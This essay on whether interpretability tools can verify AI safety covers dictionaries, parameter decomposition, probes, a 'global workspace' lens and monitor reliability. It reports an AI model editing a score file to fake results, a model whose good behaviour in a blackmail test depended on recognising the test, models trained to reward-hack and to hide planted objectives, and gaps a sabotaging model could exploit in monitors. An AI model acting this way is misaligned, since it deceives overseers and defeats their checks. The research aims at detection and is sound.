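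A list of combinations can look thorough but be incomplete. If the training text never mentioned a blue triangle, there would be no reason for the dictionary to include one, but the network could still represent it using its directions for blue and for triangles. The dictionary could similarly lack an entry for a combination of circumstances in which a model would do something harmful, leaving the inspector with no entry to check.

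Leask and colleagues found that real dictionaries combine features. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in an existing dictionary, and it broke the entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They doubt that making dictionaries larger will ever produce a single correct list, and recommend choosing the size that works best for the task. This is sensible advice for someone studying a particular behaviour, but less helpful to an inspector who wants to know that nothing is missing.

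A related fault, absorption, leaves gaps in entries that look reliable. A dictionary may have one entry for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training can reduce the sparsity penalty, as it did with the blue square, by building "starts with S" into the entry for "short" and leaving the general entry off. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature always implies another, absorption can lower this penalty without any loss of accuracy. Training therefore rewards absorption, and training for longer won't necessarily fix it.

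An entry for lying might have a similar gap. If lies about money had their own entry, the general one might not respond to them, and a monitor that watched only the general entry would miss them. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can find such gaps by training a probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the entry doesn't. But they need to know the concept already to train the probe, so the check is much less useful for the unforeseen dangers that the inventory was supposed to reveal.

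### Judging a feature by itself

Even a complete list of features would take a long time to read. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million entries for one of its models, and its researchers thought there might be far more features to find. At one minute per entry, one person would need about 280 working years to go through the list once.

Olah hopes that features come in families, which would make checking them much easier. Some neurons in vision models detect the same curve at different angles, and some in language models respond to a particular word in a particular language. Someone who understands the pattern doesn't need to study each member separately, just as a large database can be easy to understand if it has a regular structure. But a dangerous feature might be an exception to its family, and an inspector who checked only a few members could miss it.

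AI systems could also read the list. Olah sees promise in this but worries about relying on one AI system to audit another. In one test by Paulo and Belrose, automatic descriptions of entries scored 0.72 on average, where 1 is perfect, at predicting which texts would activate them. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which dictionaries for networks with random weights still received plausible descriptions. Those networks had learned nothing, so a plausible description is weak evidence that an entry represents anything the network uses.

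Some features may have no meaning outside the process that uses them. Suppose part of a network repeats an operation several times and keeps count. The counter would reach 3 whether the network was writing a recipe, a proof or a blackmail letter, so an inspector comparing the three texts would find no common subject. Even after working out that the feature was a counter, the inspector couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what operation it counted.

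Nobody knows how common such features are in language models. Researchers usually rate a feature by whether the texts that activate it have something obvious in common, so they would give a counter a poor rating and probably move on. The method therefore favours features that make sense by themselves, much as Simon suspected that the systems we notice are the separable ones.

Similarly, a feature for fraud can help a model commit fraud or detect it, and the same texts may activate the feature in both cases. To tell the difference, an inspector has to trace what the network does with the feature, which means checking a circuit rather than a single feature.

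### Decomposing the weights instead

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations, and new inputs can always produce activations it describes badly. Parameter decomposition instead works on the weights, a fixed set of numbers that the developer already has, and divides them into components that add up to the original network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tried an early version on three toy models, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer one to a small language model.

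Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets each of these components as reading how strongly the incoming activations point along the direction v and writing a proportional amount along the direction u. A component therefore describes both a small piece of computation and a property that the network represents. The last term, Δ, is whatever the components don't account for.

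Bushnaq and colleagues also train a second network to estimate how important each component is for each input. They then switch off the supposedly unimportant components, fully or partly, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. If the estimates are right, the model's output should hardly change.

This test helps with the problem of backups. Ablating the invented components D and E one at a time made each look unimportant. That conclusion would fail this test, because one of the permitted combinations switches off both together.

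The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back, which hold more than half of those parameters. Of nearly 39,000 possible components, about 10,000 were used, and an average token needed 205 of them. The table shows how well the model predicted text without Δ. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

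| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with the less important ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million entries. When OpenAI researchers replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the equivalent share was 10%. The comparison is only rough because the models are so different.

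The decomposition held up less well against deliberate attack. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components, the model's predictions had diverged moderately from the original (0.83 on a standard measure). After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the researchers say the decomposition is clearly not robust to a search that long. They doubt that complete robustness would be desirable, but an inspector who dismissed those components would be assuming that nobody will find a damaging combination.

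Because Δ is defined as the remainder, any components, even random ones, add up to the weights once Δ is included. The sum is therefore a weak guarantee, and what matters is how well the network runs without Δ. The components' effects also don't simply add up. Suppose one component sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −2. Together they make the neuron output 1, but separately they would make it output 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

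Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They say that without this modularity, nobody could divide a network into separable functional units. Their results suggest that a small language model is modular enough for the method to find many interpretable components. In one experiment, they used what they learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. But the method searches for the most separable description, and the losses in the table show that this description is incomplete. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model, or that components that are unimportant on ordinary text would stay unimportant on an unusual prompt.

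### Checking combinations

Even if the list is complete and every feature on it is harmless by itself, a combination of features can still be dangerous. For example, a model might have one feature for how much the user knows about a subject and another for how easy a claim is to verify. Both are useful for teaching, but a dishonest model could use them together to pick lies that the user is unlikely to detect.

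For a dictionary of 34 million features, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{34{,}000{,}000 \times 33{,}999{,}999}{2} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{14}$$

At a million pairs per second, checking them all would take about 18 years. More computers would shorten this, but there are also about 6.6 × 10²¹ groups of three, which would take 200 million years at the same speed. (The small model's 10,000 components form only 50 million pairs, or less than a minute's work.)

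Near-decomposability would make listing and checking every feature manageable. In a nearly decomposable network, the features might fall into 34,000 groups of 1,000, with each group affecting the others only through one summary number, like the average temperature of a room in Simon's building.

| What to check | Number of pairs | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of features | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 18 years |
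| Pairs within the same group | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 hours |
| Pairs of groups | 5.8 × 10⁸ | 10 minutes |

In an integrated network, no such grouping exists, so researchers can't safely skip any pair. Even if a grouping did exist, they would need to know it was right, and measuring every interaction to find out would again take 18 years. They could rule out some pairs from the weights, for instance when one component writes in a direction that another doesn't read. But the first component could still affect the second through other components, and many weak indirect effects can add up.

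Running the model on a lot of text and recording which features occur together doesn't solve the problem. If 100 features are active on each token, each token contains 4,950 pairs. Seeing every pair once would take at least 117 billion tokens, even if no pair occurred twice. In practice, common pairs recur constantly, and some rare ones might not occur until a user writes an unusual prompt. Superposition makes this worse, because a network adds the least error by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together. In the five-feature example, features 1 and 3 each worked perfectly until both were active at once.

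The subtler claim that Elhage and colleagues have in mind would take less time to check. If a list contained 1,000 features related to deception, pairing each with every other feature would give about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ pairs, which would take nine and a half hours to check at the same speed. This check would cover only direct interactions between two features, and it would depend on having found all the features related to deception.

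### What a partial list can do

In an integrated network, then, an inventory can show that particular features exist but can't guarantee that none are missing. Researchers can still use it to find things to test that nobody would have thought of. Barez and colleagues consider supervised methods such as probes more direct when researchers already know which concept they want, and regard sparse autoencoders as tools for exploration. For example, developers can train one dictionary on a model from before and after further training, and look for features that the two versions don't share. A new feature that responds to tests of the model's honesty would deserve attention even if researchers couldn't interpret most of the dictionary.

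Researchers can then test the suspicious entry for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, as Barez and colleagues recommend. These tests don't need the clean separation that removal does. Suppose ablating the entry makes the model more honest but worse at arithmetic. The ablation is a poor repair, but researchers have still learned that the entry affects honesty, provided that ablating other entries that harm arithmetic as much doesn't also make the model more honest.

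A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If a dictionary has no entry for sabotage, the network may have no sabotage feature, or the dictionary may have merged that feature with another or left it in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't explain. The network might also be capable of sabotage without representing it as a feature.

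## Safety methods that work without separable parts

To remove knowledge or replace a goal, engineers have to change one part of a network without damaging the rest. A detector only reads activations, so it can work even when the property it detects is spread across thousands of components that also have other functions.

### Reading a property that no component holds

Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and we want to use them to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each activation is on average 0.1 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts. Within each kind of prompt, the activations are normally distributed and independent.

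A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. If the average scores for the two kinds of prompt are d standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a single activation, d is 0.1 and the AUC is only 0.53. Now take a probe that adds up all 1,000 activations. The gap between the averages grows to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The standard deviation grows only to √1,000, or about 31.6, because independent variations partly cancel out. That makes d 3.16 and the AUC 0.99.

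| Activations added up | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.99 |

This layer fails the localization requirement. If we switched off any 20 of its activations, a probe on the other 980 would still have an AUC of 0.99.

The result depends heavily on the activations being independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.01, their variations would cancel out less, and the AUC of the full sum would drop to 0.75.

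Nothing in the calculation involves the rest of the network, so the AUC would be the same if the later layers ignored these activations. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue a great deal of information in networks' activations, and they warn that its presence supports only limited conclusions. (The language model on the grid was an example, since its map was readable at a layer where replacing the activations had no effect.)

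A detector can be useful even if it relies on a pattern that the network doesn't use, as long as the pattern holds. But the pattern may not hold on new inputs. If half of the 1,000 shifts reversed on prompts in another language, the sum would have an AUC of 0.5 on those prompts. A pattern that the network uses is probably more likely to hold, because the network would have trouble behaving the same way without it.

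Even with an AUC of 0.99, the probe raises many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If we set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger the alarm, the probe catches 80% of the harmful ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, then among a million prompts it would catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That is good enough for choosing which conversations to review more closely, but not for deciding which users to ban.

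### Probes compared with sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoders on a similar task. They tried to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

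A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a few interpretable entries would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

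Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations scored lower than a probe trained on the originals, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the dictionary had discarded something that mattered for generalization. Training the dictionary further on chat data reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

One explanation is that no small set of features captures harmful intent, as with the property in the 1,000-activation example. Another is that the network has a few suitable features but the dictionary failed to learn them. Smith and colleagues think both may be partly true. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test, which lends some support to the second explanation.

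The dictionary did help reveal a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so the dictionary's entry for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well. A probe trained on that data could have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. The DeepMind researchers cleaned the data before comparing the two methods, so the probe's success was partly due to the dictionary.

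Other studies had mostly similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that sparse autoencoders sometimes did better than simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find the accidental patterns in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness. However, Smith and colleagues cite one Anthropic test on misuse of biology in which dictionary entries had a slight advantage.

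All of these comparisons assume labelled examples, which a developer can't collect for a hidden aim that nobody has identified.

### A shared workspace for words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way to read some of a model's activations without labels. They work at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with an average for each layer:

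$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h with the subscripts ℓ and t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t in the text. The other h is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first vector would alter the second, and the researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts. They can multiply any activation by this average and convert the result into a score for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. The activation would tend to make the model say the highest-scoring words, now or later.

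These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

The workspace consists of combinations of about 25 of these word directions at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether it has a special role, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for unspoken steps such as "spider" and split each probe's direction into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part made up 10 to 15% of the direction (measured by variance), but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part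 succeeded on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers kept the workspace from changing in response. So most of what a probe detects may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

Many different processes seem to read from the workspace. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The next MLP block also amplified the word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions.

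The workspace uses the same neurons as the rest of the network, as two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). It is therefore not a separable part like a car's alternator. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that the processes around the workspace form separate modules.

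### Monitoring a common channel

A common channel could help developers monitor a network whose other processes are integrated. They don't need to understand how a plan formed if they can read it when it reaches the channel. Similarly, an inspector can learn a lot about an office where everyone's work overlaps too much to describe each department separately, if the staff settle every unusual question on a single noticeboard.

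Some of the examples from Anthropic are encouraging. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the workspace, although the model did not admit to manipulation in anything it wrote.

Reading the workspace can also reveal what a behavioural test misses. In another experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its workspace early on. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still behaved well in the great majority of runs, usually for ethical reasons,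 but some of its good behaviour had depended on recognizing the test.

Monitoring the workspace fails if the model can do something harmful without using it, and a lot of the model's work does bypass it. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, Sonnet misidentified the language of a Spanish passage but continued it in fluent Spanish. Sonnet must also have tracked line length to break lines at a regular width, yet no numbers appeared in the workspace until someone asked for the count. Gurnee and colleagues say that a harmful behaviour could likewise become automatic with enough training, and they don't consider monitoring the workspace sufficient.

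The words can also be ambiguous. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared both when a model was fabricating something and when another model correctly recognized that its search results were fabricated. The lens lists words without the relations between them, so it may not reveal who is deceiving whom. It can also miss a concept that has no single-word name.

A model relies less on the workspace when it writes out its reasoning. When researchers suppressed the workspace, the model's ability to solve math problems directly fell much more than its ability to solve them step by step in writing. A monitor for a reasoning model would therefore have to read the text as well as the activations.

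The lens has mostly been used on Anthropic's own models so far. In the commentary, however, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Nobody knows the objectives of an ordinary model, so researchers test auditing methods on models they have trained to have a known objective. Marks and his colleagues trained a model to believe that the automatic graders used in its training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. They then tested whether teams of auditors could discover the objective, with or without access to the model's internals.

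Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to this model at the start of its answers. They used prompts that invited the biased behaviour, prompts that asked the model about itself, and unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 in all three groups. Neither word appeared for any prompt in a version of the model without the planted objective. A simpler lens, which skips the averaging step and reads each layer as if it were the last, found neither word in the model with the objective.

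This is a good result for a method that doesn't need to find the component that stores the objective. However, the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the top words were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know what to look for might have missed those two. The planted objective also suited the lens because it concerned things with common one-word names that the model had presumably read a lot about in training. An objective that arose gradually from rewards might not concern things with such names.

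### Comparing a model before and after training

Developers usually have earlier versions of a model, and comparing activations across versions makes it easier to notice what is unusual about the current one. This works whether or not the network has separable parts, because the comparison can use any change in the activations, no matter how widely training has spread it.

In one such comparison, Gurnee and colleagues used four versions of a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared among the top ten at the start of the answer.

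| Version | Deception-related words |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | Almost none |
| After reading documents about cheating | Many |
| After being rewarded on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | Most |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

When the model was asked for a program to check credit card numbers, the lens's top words included "code" and "request" for the ordinary version, and "fake" and "secretly" for the other three. The latter words appeared before the model had received any rewards for cheating, and they remained after safety training, which had made the model behave well in conversations but not in longer coding tasks. On prompts unrelated to code, the lens found no sign of the problem in any version, so an audit using only such prompts would have missed it.

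Developers want some differences between versions. For example, Gurnee and colleagues also compared Sonnet with the base model Anthropic made it from, which was trained only to predict text. They gave both models a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and felt no more pain. At that point in the message, Sonnet's top words included "dangerous", while the base model's included "pain".

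Someone therefore has to judge which changes matter, and intervening on them can help. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work. On a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its workspace. Removing 176 such word directions raised the score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. The comparison had therefore identified a change that accounted for most of the improvement.

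That experiment also suggests a risk, because if training can add honest words to the workspace, it might also be able to remove incriminating ones. A developer who trained a model until "fraud" no longer appeared there might have made the model honest, or might only have removed a warning sign.

Comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a problem that both share. The researchers knew their first version was clean because other researchers had planted the problem later. A developer may have no clean version if a harmful tendency comes from the original training data.

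### Studying whole-network representations

Probes and the Jacobian lens read patterns across many neurons without tracing the mechanism behind them. Hendrycks and Hiscott think safety research should mostly work at this level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, they argue that neural networks are complex systems with huge numbers of components and weak connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

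Part of their argument is that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for somebody to remember would be under a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, a vastly smaller model should be able to do the same job. This seems a strong argument against understanding a whole model in detail, but it is a weak one against explaining a single mechanism, such as the curve circuit in InceptionV1.

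Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from past interpretability research. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. The components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were apparently only part of the mechanism. Models also often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that the organization of the components matters more than any one of them. But models would also behave this way if some components acted as backups for others, and researchers can sometimes trace backups.

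"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" recommends treating patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units and using them to detect or steer traits such as honesty. Results from DeepMind support this approach, since a probe on a whole layer's activity performed better than a sparse autoencoder, which was supposed to break that activity into meaningful pieces.

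But the weather analogy depends on something like near-decomposability. Temperature and pressure are useful in forecasts because the average behaviour of molecules matters and their individual paths mostly don't, which is much like Simon's second condition. The approach needs a network to have good summaries of this kind. A network could have them without having separable parts, so the approach assumes less than the plans for removal and goal replacement do.

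The main objection is that coarse methods give weaker assurance against rare behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves warn that a compressed explanation loses unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A probe can miss them too. Suppose that 1% of harmful prompts affect a different set of activations from the 1,000 in our example. The probe would rank those prompts no better than chance, but its overall AUC would fall only from 0.987 to 0.982, a drop that a developer would hardly notice.

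Concealed behaviour is even harder to handle in this way because a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Sonnet did in the blackmail scenario. A probe trained on the deception that developers caught may also miss more careful kinds.

A complete account of the network's mechanisms would deal with both problems, because it would include mechanisms that rarely operate. But nobody has such an account, and a partial one would also miss some mechanisms. For now, developers can either use coarse methods, which give weak assurance, or wait for stronger assurance that may never be available.

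### Plans that degrade gracefully

Rohin Shah made a similar argument against Wentworth's plan to retarget a network's search. He preferred plans that "degrade gracefully", meaning they still achieve something when the interpretability tools are poor.

His example was debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if interpretability tools let a debater prove only that certain neurons are active in its opponent, it could still point out that the opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens, and the judge could take that into account. Better tools would make the evidence stronger, but debate could already benefit from limited ones.

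Retargeting can't partly succeed in the same way. If engineers find the concept of what the user wants but not the search, they have nothing to connect the concept to. Replacing only part of a goal could even be worse than leaving it alone, because the new part would conflict with the rest.

The value of a weak detector depends on how its failures are distributed. Suppose a monitor notices 30% of a model's attempts at sabotage, and the model makes ten attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance of noticing at least one attempt is

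$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

But if the monitor always detects some methods of sabotage and never detects others, the chance of catching the model doesn't rise when it uses the same method ten times. The chance stays at 30% if the model picks the method at random, and is lower if the model can predict which methods the monitor misses. A second monitor helps most if it fails in different cases, which is a reason to combine a probe with the Jacobian lens and ordinary checks of what the model writes.

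Shah conceded that, on some assumptions, this kind of evidence might not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. One such assumption is that a single undetected attempt would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The 97% would then not be reassuring, because a monitor that detects 30% of attempts would miss the first one 70% of the time.
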